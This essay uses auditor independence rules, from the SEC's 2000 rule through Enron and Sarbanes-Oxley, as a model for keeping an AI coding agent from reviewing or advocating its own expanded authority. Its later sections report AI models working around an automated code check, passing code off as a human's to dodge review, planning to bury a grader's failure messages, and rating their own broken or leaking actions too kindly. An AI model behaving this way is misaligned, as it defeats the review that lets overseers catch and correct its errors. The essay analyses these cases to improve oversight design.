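# Auditor independence rules as a model for separating an AI system's advice from the review of its authority

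## What the auditor independence rules are and why they were adopted

Auditor independence rules limit the ties that an accounting firm may have with a company it audits. They cover investments, jobs, family connections and, most contentiously, the other services that the firm sells to the company. The best-known U.S. rules come from the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The act barred audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms. People who write rules for AI now face the related problem of how to keep an AI system from steering the decisions that widen its own authority. The audit rules are a possible model, and there is more than twenty years of experience with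 them.

### What an audit is and who pays for it

A public company's managers prepare its financial statements. They decide how to value an asset or when to book a sale, and they often hold shares and earn bonuses that depend on the result. So an outside accountant examines the statements and gives an opinion on them. In a February 2001 letter to Andersen, Enron (2001) described the purpose in the standard words, as an opinion on whether the statements "present fairly in all material respects" the company's position, results and cash flows. "Material" means, roughly, big enough to matter to an investor. The auditor is paid for this opinion and doesn't write the accounts or run the company.

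Investors and lenders need that judgment because they can't inspect the books themselves, but the company pays for it. Federal securities law requires public companies to file audited statements, so a company that wants access to the market has to hire an auditor. Congress could have created a corps of government-paid auditors. Instead, it left the work to private firms and required them to be independent. This gave the firms a guaranteed market, but also customers with an obvious interest in what the audits conclude. Most of the later rules try to limit this conflict of interest.

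### The SEC's rule of 2000

For a long time the problem looked manageable because audit firms mostly did audits, but then their consulting business grew rapidly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reported in its November 2000 *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* that management consulting and similar work brought the five largest accounting firms more than $15 billion in 1999. That was about half of their revenue, up from 13% in 1981. Revenue from this work grew by 26% a year between 1993 and 1999, while audit revenue grew by 9%. Witnesses told the SEC that some firms sold audits at a loss to win clients they could then sell consulting to. The accountants' professional association, the AICPA, had published a guide titled *Make Audits Pay*, which taught auditors step by step how to become "business advisers" to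 the companies they audited.

The SEC had two separate worries about auditors providing other services to the companies they audit. The first was that the more money an auditor stands to lose if a client leaves, the harder it is to tell that client no. The second was that a firm that keeps a company's books and then audits them is checking its own work, even if it keeps the books for free.

When the SEC proposed to restrict consulting by auditors, it received almost 3,000 comment letters and held four days of hearings with nearly 100 witnesses. A Senate subcommittee also held a hearing. Anyone who proposes a similar rule for AI will meet most of the objections raised then.

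Some opponents argued that clients had always paid their auditors, so Congress must have accepted the conflict of interest. The SEC answered that tolerating an unavoidable conflict doesn't mean approving every avoidable one, which seems right. Others argued that the stakes were small. Only about 10% of the big firms' revenue came from consulting for public companies that they also audited, and almost three-quarters of those companies had bought no consulting from their auditor in 1999. The SEC replied that the share of clients that paid more for consulting than for the audit had more than tripled in two years, to 4.6%. That reply is weak by itself, because the share was still small.

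The SEC had a stronger answer to the claim that reputation keeps auditors honest. An audit firm has a reputation to protect, but the partner who runs an audit gets much of their income from that one client, while the damage from a failed audit is spread across the whole firm. Firm-wide averages can therefore look harmless even when a partner depends heavily on one client.

Opponents also claimed that consultants learn things about a company that make its audit better. They had some evidence. A panel on audit effectiveness had found that where auditors also sold other services, those services helped the audit in about a quarter of the cases. The SEC replied that three-quarters of clients bought no consulting and nobody thought their audits were bad. (This is the same figure that the opponents had used to show that the problem was small. It helps both sides.)

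No study conclusively linked consulting to failed audits, and the SEC acknowledged this. It argued that such proof would almost never turn up, because bias is subtle and the relevant documents usually stay under seal. It compared waiting for proof to demanding that every breach of a fire code cause a fire. The chief executive of one accounting firm had suggested waiting until there was "a train wreck or a stockmarket crash," and Enron filed for bankruptcy about a year after the SEC published the rule.

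The final rules were a compromise, which the SEC itself described as "significantly less restrictive than the proposed rules." The SEC acknowledged that a total ban on non-audit services (anything an audit firm sells to a company it audits, other than the audit itself) would give the greatest assurance of independence, but chose not to adopt one. Instead, it listed nine services that would impair an auditor's independence, most of which the profession's own standards already restricted. It gave firms until August 2002 to comply with the restrictions on two of them, valuation and internal audit. It also required companies to disclose what they paid their auditor for the audit and for other services.

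### Independence in fact and in appearance

The 2000 rule also defined independence, and that definition has lasted. An auditor is independent in fact if they are unbiased and willing to go wherever the evidence leads. Nobody can observe an auditor's state of mind without something like a confession or a bribe, so the rule also requires independence in appearance. An auditor fails this test if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor can't judge objectively and impartially. The SEC changed "perceive" to "conclude" in the final text to make it clearer that one person's suspicion isn't enough.

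Some commenters wanted the SEC to drop the requirement that auditors appear independent and require only that they be independent in fact. The agency replied that this would make the rule vaguer, because regulators would have to investigate an accountant's state of mind instead of contracts and fees. An audit that nobody trusts is also of little use, however honest the auditor was.

Evidence of investors' views was mixed. In one survey, 91% of investors found audited statements credible. In another, 80% wanted restrictions on consulting, while two professors submitted a study in which non-audit services made people trust the auditor more. The SEC decided that reasonable concerns mattered even if only a minority of investors held them. The appearance test therefore depends more on a judgment about which ties should concern investors than on how many investors are concerned.

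To apply the standard, the SEC looks first at four guiding principles:

- The auditor and the company should not have a mutual or a conflicting interest. An auditor who owns the company's shares gains when it looks healthy. An auditor who is suing the company has the opposite problem.
- The auditor should not audit its own work. Someone who valued an important asset in June is less likely to question the figure in December.
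- The auditor should not act as the company's management or as its employee. An auditor who makes management's decisions will later have to audit their financial consequences.
- The auditor should not be the company's advocate. *Make Audits Pay* stated outright that a business adviser "is a client advocate," and an auditor's duty runs to the public.

The SEC planned to put these principles in the rule, but moved them to an introductory note after commenters found them too general. The note precedes a general standard and a list of specific forbidden ties. The list is open-ended, but in June 2022 the SEC's accounting staff complained in *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence* that firms often treated it as complete and looked no further when they found no match. The staff wrote that complying with the list is "necessary but not sufficient," and counted four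 enforcement actions in the previous decade that rested mainly on the general standard. A broad principle behind a specific list is useful, but regulators have seldom brought a case on the principle alone.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trader, used complicated partnerships to manage its trading risks and move debt off its books. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran one of these partnerships while it did business with Enron. In its *Schedule 14A*, a statement prepared for shareholders in early 2001, Enron disclosed derivative deals with Fastow's partnership on a nominal $2.1 billion of assets and assured shareholders that the terms were reasonable.

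The same document describes Enron's audit committee, the group of directors that dealt with the auditor. All six members were independent, according to Enron. The committee met five times in 2000, discussed Andersen's independence with Andersen, and recommended the accounts to the board. One member, the former British energy secretary John Wakeham, also received $72,000 from Enron that year for advice on its European business.

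Enron then collapsed within a few weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service. On October 16, 2001, it reported a quarterly loss of $618 million. On November 8 it cut the earnings it had reported since 1997 by $586 million. In the filing that announced this, Enron (2001) attributed some of the corrections to a further review of related-party deals, which are deals with insiders or entities close to them. It filed for bankruptcy on December 2. A subcommittee chairman said at a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing that more than 4,000 employees had lost their jobs and $70 billion in wealth had disappeared.

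Andersen approved Enron's accounts while also selling the company advice. *Andersen approves Enron accounts plan* (Accountancy Age, 2001) put the firm's fees for 2000 at $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Congressional investigators later found notes of a February 2001 meeting at which Andersen staff discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest. According to Fox News (2015), the staff estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, judged that they could manage the risks, and kept the client. In January 2002 Andersen fired the partner in charge of the Enron audit. By then, Democracy Now! reported in *Money and Connections Bought Enron Power*, the firm had admitted destroying thousands of documents and e-mails after it learned of the SEC's investigation. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice that June, which ended its work auditing public companies.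 The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, too late to save the business.

Andersen argued in its defense that Enron had made the decisions. When a special committee of Enron's board published a report on the collapse, Andersen (2002) dismissed it as "nothing more than a self-review." The objection was fair, but it also applied to Andersen, which had audited transactions it had advised Enron on.

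In a guide to its reports on Enron, the Congressional Research Service (2002) described as an important question whether Andersen had compromised its independence through "extensive consulting work." Non-audit work made up about 52% of what Enron paid Andersen, a lower share than at most companies. In the figures that companies had to publish under the SEC's new rule, non-audit services took 72% of all payments to auditors, with a median of 61%, according to Sustainability Reports' *IRRC Finds Companies Pay High Proportion of Non-Audit Related Fees to Auditors*. (The SEC's own earlier figures were much lower, partly because they left out tax work.) The fees alone can't show whether consulting compromised Enron's audit, since many companies paid their auditors a larger share for non-audit work without a similar scandal.

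Enron's $25 million audit fee was more unusual than the $27 million it paid Andersen for consulting. The Los Angeles Times (2002) found that the other nine companies at the top of the Fortune 500 paid an average of $14.5 million for their audits, and only Citigroup paid more than Enron. Andersen attributed the fee to the size and complexity of Enron's business. A complete ban on consulting would have eliminated the consulting fees, but Andersen would still have received $25 million a year that depended on keeping Enron happy.

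### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

President George W. Bush signed the act on July 30, 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability* reports that some have described it as the most important securities legislation since the laws of 1933 and 1934 that followed the stock market crash. The ban on consulting is one of several ways the act's provisions on auditors address the problem.

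| Part of the act | What it does | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Section 201 | Bars an audit firm from selling listed non-audit services, such as bookkeeping, to a company it audits | Fees that the auditor fears to lose; auditors who check their own work |
| Section 202 | Makes the audit committee approve in advance the audit and, with a small exception, any other service the auditor may still sell | Managers who reward a friendly auditor with extra work |
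| Section 203 | Makes the partners who lead and review an audit rotate off it | Auditors who grow too comfortable with a client |
| Section 206 | Bars a firm from auditing a company if one of its top executives worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year | Auditors who go easy on a future employer, or on a former colleague |
| Section 301 | Gives a committee of independent directors the job of hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor | Managers who choose their own examiner |
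| Section 303 | Forbids officers and directors to coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor | An honest auditor who works from false evidence |
| Title I | Creates the PCAOB, under the SEC's supervision, to register, inspect and discipline audit firms | A profession that polices itself |

Section 303 is the only entry in the table that puts the duty on the people being audited. An auditor with no ties to a company can still sign off on bad accounts if managers give it bad information, and restrictions on consulting don't prevent that.

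Section 301 partly addresses the $25 million problem. The company still pays the auditor, but its managers no longer choose the auditor, and the directors who do may not take consulting fees from the company as Wakeham did. Title I addressed a weakness the SEC had noticed in 2000, when it remarked that the profession's self-regulatory body had stopped publishing data on how much consulting audit firms did.

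### The same problem with AI systems

Organizations that use AI systems repeatedly have to decide how much the systems may do alone. An authorization, as used here, is a decision to let a system do something that previously needed human approval. AI systems now help prepare the evidence for these decisions. A coding agent can write the tests that measure its own reliability, summarize the log of its own mistakes and draft the memo that recommends letting it change live software without sign-off. By the SEC's principles, that agent is auditing its own work and acting as an advocate in its own case. One can object to this arrangement without first settling whether the agent "wants" anything, much as the SEC objected to bookkeeping by auditors without proving that any particular auditor was biased. The worry about fees applies less clearly, since the agent earns none, although the company that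 sells it does. A complete ban on the agent's involvement also has a drawback that a ban on consulting mostly didn't have, because the agent may be the best source of information about what it did and why.

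## Identifying who advises, who reviews and who is under review

In an audit, the company and its auditor are easy to tell apart because they are separate organizations. The coding agent described above doesn't fit neatly into either role, so anyone who borrows the audit rules must first decide which party each rule should bind.

### The merge decision

Suppose a software company, the developer, has built an AI coding agent and uses it on its own products. The agent writes and submits a change. An engineer reads it and, if it looks right, merges it into the main copy of the code. The change then goes into production, the version that customers use. The engineers can't keep up, and someone proposes authorizing the agent to merge its own changes without their approval.

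The developer will first want evidence of how often engineers rejected the agent's changes, how many of the accepted changes caused an outage, whether the automated tests would catch a bad change, and how quickly staff could undo one. Whoever compiles this evidence has to use judgment. If one of the agent's changes exposed an old fault in a database and the site went down for an hour, they could count the outage as the agent's failure or the database's. These choices can change the failure rate substantially without anyone writing anything false.

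The agent is the system under review, because the decision would widen its authority. An adviser is anyone who recommends a decision or shapes the case for it, including whoever sorts the incidents. The reviewer checks the evidence and gives an opinion on it. The decision-maker, perhaps the head of engineering, then grants or refuses the authorization.

| In an audit | In the merge decision | Where the match is loose |
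|---|---|---|
| Audited company | The coding agent, as the system under review | A court can fine a company. A fine for the agent's conduct would fall on the developer. |
| Management, which prepares the accounts | The team that runs the agent and compiles the evidence | The team may hand much of this work to the agent. |
| Consultant | The adviser | Consultants send invoices, which leave a record. An agent's advice may be a few lines in a memo that someone else signs. |
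| Auditor | The reviewer | An audit firm is a separate business. The reviewer may be a colleague, or another copy of the agent. |
| Audit committee | People who choose the reviewer and don't answer to the team that runs the agent | The developer may have no such group. |
| Investors and lenders, who rely on the opinion | The decision-maker | Investors are outsiders. The head of engineering works for the developer and may want faster releases. |
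| PCAOB | An outside body that inspects reviewers | Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models, but that makes it more like an extra reviewer. |

### Whom the act restrains

The Sarbanes-Oxley ban on consulting applies to the auditor and leaves the audited company free to argue its case. Enron's managers could tell Andersen why they thought their accounting for the partnerships was right, and even under the act they could have hired any other firm to help them make the argument. Section 303 prohibits lies and threats but not honest, self-interested persuasion, which auditors expect.

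The agent is in the company's position when it drafts a memo recommending that the developer let it merge its own changes. If an engineer with no connection to the project checks the memo against the evidence, the arrangement meets the act's standards, because the party under review has made its case and someone independent has examined it. The ban on consulting restrains the auditor, so it is no precedent for a rule against the agent's memo, which would restrain the party under review. A closer precedent is asking a chief executive to leave the room while the directors discuss the chief executive's pay.

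The comparison with auditing works better when the agent is also the reviewer. Congress didn't need to write a rule for companies that audit themselves, because securities law already required an outside accountant. No similar requirement separates the roles inside a software team. One model can write the code, recommend its own promotion and grade the recommendation. The developer might run four copies of it under different names, one each for coding, testing, memo-writing and review. The copies would technically satisfy a rule that "the reviewer must not also be the adviser", since each has only one job.

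A workable rule therefore has to define when two systems count as one. Two copies of the same model with different instructions should count as one, or the rule is very easy to avoid. Newer versions and other members of the same model family (models from one developer that share training data, methods or a common base) are harder to classify. The answer depends partly on how much models favor related models and how often related models make the same mistakes, both of which researchers can measure.

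Two similar-sounding prohibitions have very different support. A ban on advice from the reviewer copies the act, but a ban on advice from the system under review goes further, so its supporters can't justify it just by pointing to Enron. They might reasonably argue that a company's managers usually face auditors with the time and staff to challenge them, while a busy engineering team may have nobody to write a competing memo. But that argument is about how people use an AI system's advice, which the history of auditing doesn't settle.

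### The four principles applied to the example

The SEC's four principles also apply to the reviewer, so the result depends on who reviews. In the worst arrangement, the agent sorts the incidents, writes the tests and drafts the memo, and then a second copy of the agent reviews the whole file.

Having a second copy of an agent review the agent's code and tests breaches the principle against auditing one's own work. If the agent misunderstood what a function should do, it may have written both the function and a test that accepts the wrong result. The second copy starts from the same understanding and could easily approve both.

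It also breaches the principle against advocacy. The model recommended the authorization and is now supposed to judge impartially whether the evidence supports it. A fresh session removes the model's memory of writing the memo, but not whatever disposition produced the recommendation.

The principle against acting as management applies here too, though a little less obviously, because the agent has no management title. Deciding which outages count as the agent's fault is a management judgment, much like deciding which losses belong in this year's accounts. A reviewer who made that judgment shouldn't assess it.

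It is much less clear whether the agent has a mutual or conflicting interest. It owns no shares and earns no fee, but an approval step stands between a coding agent and a finished task, and agents have been documented working around such steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report on tests and risks published with the model, describes an early version that ran into an automated check on proposed code changes, which had blocked a change by mistake. The model ran its own copy of the check, split up the input until it found what had triggered the block, and worked around it.

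Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an automated grader that repeatedly reported to the model that its tests were failing. The model read the grader's script, concluded that the grader was wrong, and planned to produce enough clean output to push every mention of failure out of the text the grader checked.

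These cases are rare. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and judged that these attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at a goal of the model's own. That differs from a shareholder's interest in a rising share price. Still, the arrangement fails the appearance test, because a reasonable observer who knew about these cases would hesitate to let such an agent judge whether it needs an approval step.

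A better arrangement would use a security engineer from another department as the reviewer. She didn't write the code, sort the incidents or recommend anything, so this arrangement satisfies three of the four principles. In its memo, the agent still argues for the authorization, but it is now only the party under review. On the remaining principle, which concerns interests, the engineer has a plainer conflict than the agent does. She draws a salary from the developer and may own its shares, and an outside auditor could do neither.

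The engineer also has to work from tests and an incident list that the agent prepared. Every auditor starts from records the client prepared, so this doesn't breach independence. But auditors check samples of those records against outside evidence. She would have to do the same, by writing some tests herself and re-sorting some of the incidents from the raw logs.

### What Anthropic's system cards document

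Anthropic, a major AI developer, already mixes these roles and discloses this in its system cards. The decisions described there concern model releases and their safeguards, not permission to merge code, but they raise the same questions.

The clearest case of self-review appears in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Under time pressure, staff used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the tools that measure it. The company judged the risk small because it thought its standard training was unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals of that kind, and it had found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6.

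The lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds, because some of the search for it may have run on infrastructure the model had helped repair. The argument isn't entirely circular, since outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested the model. But both reasons address only deliberate sabotage. An honest mistake in a repaired test could also distort a result, and the SEC's concern about auditors keeping their clients' books never depended on dishonesty. Anthropic made a similar point when it warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

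The repaired tests probably did not matter much for one important decision, which was whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A yes would have triggered further safety requirements. The model had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily say no, so the company relied mainly on its own staff's judgment instead of the compromised measurement. It used qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job with the tools then available or expected soon.

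The company separated the human roles much like the division between adviser, reviewer and decision-maker. Specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report, a different team called Alignment Stress Testing criticized it, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. The weakness was that the model under review had worked on the material the specialists started from. An organization chart would show the three separate groups of people but not the model's involvement.

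Two months later, Anthropic assigned the reviewer's role to a model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that the company released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, while a stronger model, Mythos Preview, remained available only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. Before the release, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the card's alignment assessment, which covers whether Opus 4.7 behaves as intended, and asked whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out serious concerns. Mythos Preview could also read relevant internal Slack discussions, according to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*, a commentary on the card.

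Mythos Preview's review called the draft a fair summary but raised real reservations. Some headline points were milder than the detailed findings. The draft's writers had worked under time pressure and wanted more time to explain some results, and they had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic printed these criticisms in the card.

By audit standards, this is an improvement on the Opus 4.6 case because the reviewer was not the system under review. But the same developer made both models, chose the reviewer and wrote its instructions. In a risk report on the reviewer, Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released so far, but added that it sometimes took "concerning actions to work around obstacles to task success."

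Anthropic's question was also narrow. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that Mythos Preview had to judge whether the draft matched the company's internal findings, not whether those findings were right about Opus 4.7. He also doubted that the instructions invited complete candor. Similarly, an auditor who only compared the accounts with the minutes of management meetings would catch managers who told investors something different from what they told each other, but not managers who were sincerely wrong.

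Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, defended the method in comments that thezvi reprinted. He argued that outsiders can't see a company's internal discussions, so they have to trust somebody's account of them. He thought it was easier to trust a company not to lie about what a model answered than to trust the company's own judgment on a messy question where it has a stake. This is a fair point, but it depends on the model giving a different answer when the draft is bad. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked Anthropic to check this by giving the model summaries altered to be unreasonable to various degrees. Anthropic did not mention such a test in its later accounts of the reviews for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

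Anthropic has continued the practice, which it calls experimental. Mythos Preview reviewed the draft on Opus 4.8 in May, the June card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 has a section with the same title, and Mythos 5 reviewed the draft on Opus 5 in July. Anthropic reported that in the May review, Mythos Preview found its earlier review of Opus 4.7 and wrote nearly the same thing again unless staff told it not to look, a problem auditors would recognize. Staff added an instruction to avoid the old reviews.

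A reviewer that would fail the SEC's test can still find real omissions. The May review noted that no evaluation specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 tailored its behavior to whatever was grading it in training, and Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements. The July review identified two larger gaps. The draft hadn't discussed how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, although internal reports suggested that the model could pass on the agents' claims to users without checking them. The draft had also understated how often the model made confident claims and later took them back. Most of what the reviewer found, though, was already in the developer's internal records, and nobody knows what a less closely connected reviewer would have added.

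Anthropic printed the July review as Mythos 5's suggested text, but it is written in the company's voice and ends with the statement that "we made revisions in response to this review." The reviewer's report thus includes the company's reply to it. An employee may have added the sentence later, or the model may have supplied it in advance. An auditor who drafted management's response to an audit would be doing management's job. Keeping the two texts apart would take almost no effort.

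To study Opus 4.8's behavior in training, Anthropic used tools built on Opus 4.7 to summarize several hundred thousand transcripts. The whole alignment assessment took somewhat over a hundred hours of expert time. If the experts had spent a hundred hours on those transcripts alone, they would have had about a second for each, so a strict ban on AI-prepared evidence would leave most of the transcripts unread.

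A developer would find it harder to defend asking its own model to rate how much of the company's research the model leads, because a team that wanted to give its coding agent more authority would naturally cite the result. Under the audit standard, this would be self-review even if every rating were correct.

### Whether audit concepts apply to AI at all

Some accountants think that the audit standard applies in full and that AI developers plainly fail it. *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why*, an opinion column in the trade magazine Accounting Today, sets three conditions for a credible check. The auditor must be independent of the organization it audits, have unrestricted access to its records, and apply a standard set by someone else. The column concludes that AI developers meet none of these conditions, because the same company builds the system, defines reliability,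 runs the tests and reports the results.

Unlike the table above, this mapping puts the developer in the place of the audited company and treats the AI system as the developer's product. That makes sense when deciding whether to trust a vendor's model, but it is incomplete for the merge decision, because a developer could hire an excellent outside reviewer and still let the agent write all the evidence.

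The column also overstates the lack of independence. Outside groups do test models before release, and Anthropic reported that METR, a research organization, had reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's own about Mythos 5's ability to do AI research. But the developer still runs most of the tests. The column's argument about standards is stronger. Between its April and May cards, Anthropic rewrote the threshold at which it considers a model dangerous for developing new chemical and biological weapons. The company called this a clarification and said its earlier conclusions would hold under either version. That may well be true, but an audited company can't reword the accounting rules between one report and the next.

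Thomas defends AI reviewers because they can read material that a company won't share with outsiders, and Mythos Preview could read a great deal of it. But the column's argument would rule out Mythos Preview as a reviewer because it isn't independent. Financial auditors have both access and independence, because they work for a separate firm and read confidential records under a duty not to disclose them. thezvi suggested a partial compromise, in which selected outsiders question the reviewing model directly while it has access to internal material, and the company monitors the conversation for leaks. The outsiders would choose the questions, but the developer's model would still answer them.

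A harder objection is that an audit opinion mostly concerns the past, while an authorization depends on a prediction of future behavior. An AI system's answers can change when a question is reworded, whereas a company's sales for last year stay the same however the auditor asks about them. Accounting Today lists this instability among the failures that should worry accountants, alongside omitted facts and invented sources. In the merge example, the agent might pass a risky change on Monday and reject the same change on Tuesday because its description had been reworded. Even an independent reviewer would miss this if they checked each past decision only once. They would need to run the same cases repeatedly with small variations.

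The column's more modest proposal, and its most useful one for the merge decision, is to treat anything an AI system reports about its own reliability as a "management representation," the auditors' term for a statement by the company's managers. Auditors collect these statements and read them carefully, but don't accept them as sufficient proof. (The column doesn't quite follow its own advice, since it cites chatbots' admissions that users can't verify their reliability.) The engineer who reviews the merge decision could likewise use the agent's memo to find incidents worth checking, but rely only on claims she could confirm from the logs or her own tests.

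## Measuring how far a conflict of interest bends the review

An engineer who rewrites tests and re-sorts incidents from raw logs takes up time the developer would rather spend on releases. This work is justified only if a conflict of interest changes what reviewers conclude and they can't correct for it just by trying. After Enron, psychologists tested both points on people, and AI researchers have since measured how models rate their own work.

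### Experiments with auditors and paid volunteers

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that most auditor bias is unconscious, whereas economists who study auditing have usually assumed it is deliberate. An auditor who wants to keep a client reads ambiguous evidence in the client's favor, and small concessions lead to larger ones. In the first year the auditor lets a borderline practice pass. In the second, objecting to something slightly worse would mean admitting the earlier mistake, and by the fourth the auditor is helping to hide the practices. The paper offers this as a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts.

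Three of the four authors later published experiments on the unconscious part. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors at a Big Four firm five accounting problems with no clear answer under the rules. In one, a company pays $200 million for a losing football team whose debts exceed its assets by $12 million, and records the $212 million difference as an asset. The researchers told half of the auditors that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor.

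The auditors who worked for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those who worked for the investor. When the researchers asked for the right figures, the company's auditors also gave somewhat more favorable ones, but the researchers did not count that difference as statistically significant. (The test statistic and the p-value they printed don't match, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

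The difference was a modest eight percentage points, but it came from changing a few words in a questionnaire. These auditors never met a client and earned nothing by pleasing one. They also had unusual reasons to be careful, since all of them had recently moved from Andersen after its conviction and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias." The experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, and the investor's auditors may have been too strict.

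In a second experiment, the researchers put 112 paid volunteers, with an average age of 24, into groups of four to negotiate the sale of a company called E-Settle. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and all four read the same background material. After advising their own side, the agents privately gave the researchers a valuation. The researchers asked them to be as impartial as they could and paid them an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of a benchmark of $14 million, the value eight accounting and finance professors had put on the company. Even so, sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

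The agents knew that their role had affected them, but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by an average of $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a follow-up with another 112 people, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were. Telling a conflicted reviewer to correct for the conflict therefore won't help much, because the reviewer doesn't know how large the correction should be.

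In the second experiment, the researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the prospect of future business. The type of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations, and in the follow-up, neither did spending a few minutes getting to know the client. Taking a side seems to have been enough to bias the valuations, which raises doubts about rules built around fees. However, each combination of role and payment had only about nine agents, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of payment.

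Payment did affect the advice agents gave their clients. Agents who hoped for future business endorsed the client's own valuation outright only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time in the other groups. Most of those who suggested a change told the client to be more demanding, perhaps because they were competing for work and wanted to look useful.

### The objection about reputation and lawsuits

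The participants in Moore and colleagues' experiments could not lose a license or face a lawsuit over their answers, and the researchers acknowledged that this was perhaps the experiments' most serious limitation. Some accounting researchers argue that such threats are enough to offset the incentives to please a client.

They replied that an auditor who objects will disappoint a familiar client immediately, while a lawsuit may come years later or never. The experiments give this reply some support, because a penalty mostly gives people a reason to try harder to be accurate, and the agents stayed biased even when they had such a reason. But a $3 incentive is much weaker than the threat of prison. Fear of a lawsuit can also lead a firm to change its procedures, for example by adding a second partner's review, which could catch a bias that the first partner never notices. Auditors face these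 penalties in real audits, and the evidence is mixed on whether consulting fees bias them.

Moore had already doubted that penalties or disclosure would solve the problem. He, Bazerman and Loewenstein argued in an article, according to a summary by Management And Accounting Web, that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not address unconscious bias and that disclosing a conflict could make an auditor more biased. The 2006 article by Moore and colleagues suggests a more useful remedy, which is to have people justify their judgments to someone whose opinion they don't know. People tend to drift toward that person's opinion when they already know it, and they think more critically when they can't guess it. In the merge decision, everyone may know that the head of engineering wants faster releases. The security engineer would judge better if she answered to someone whose preference she didn't know.

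### When a model judges what it has just produced

Coding agents often write a change and are then asked whether it is safe to merge. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether having written the change makes their answers too generous. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which made some of the models tested. The paper gives the number of models as ten but lists eleven, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Most of these have newer successors.

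The researchers had models rate the same piece of work under different arrangements. In the baseline, a user pastes a code patch into a new conversation and asks for a rating. In the "previous turn" arrangement, the patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the "same turn" arrangement, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply. The baseline and previous-turn arrangements use an identical patch, so a preference for the model's own coding style can't explain a difference between their ratings.

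The correctness experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a patch works. It used problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that there would be plenty of plausible wrong answers. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

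The score was 0.99 in the baseline. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated a patch from its own previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. At 0.89, the rater put about one pair in nine in the wrong order, compared with about one in a hundred in the baseline. The score fell mostly because the model gave broken patches higher ratings, while its ratings for working patches rose less. Overrating broken patches is the most harmful error for an approval step, which exists to catch them. Khullar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that similarly found that models' preference for their own answers did the most harm when those answers were wrong.

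In the security tests, the researchers planted comments in the code, supposedly from its maintainers, that told the model to do something unsafe. They kept only the cases in which the model obeyed. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve the dangerous patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary patches, because the test used only these cases.

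The largest swings came from simulated office work. In one scenario, an AI assistant under threat of replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

The bias is strongest when a model actually produced what it is judging. To check whether models give kinder ratings to anything in their own side of a conversation, the researchers put one model's patches into another model's earlier turns, as if the second model had written them. The bias mostly shrank or disappeared. In the correctness test, the score stayed at 0.99 in both self-attributing arrangements when the patches came from elsewhere. However, the bias also appeared in 200 computer-use scenarios with actions the researchers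 had prepared in advance.

Nobody has established why this happens. Khullar and colleagues compare it to people defending choices they have already made, and suggest that training a model to behave like one consistent agent may make it reluctant to contradict itself. Letting a model reason more before it answered did not reliably help. The direction of the effect varied when models judged prepared essays they hadn't written. When the conversation attributed an essay to them, seven of ten models judged it more harshly on average, by as much as 2.4 points out of 10.

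This can mislead the developer in the merge example. Suppose the developer tests the agent as a reviewer on an archive of patches by other models and employees, and the agent passes with a score of 0.99. That score accurately measures how well the agent reviews others' patches, but the developer then has it review its own at the end of each session, where its score could be closer to 0.9.

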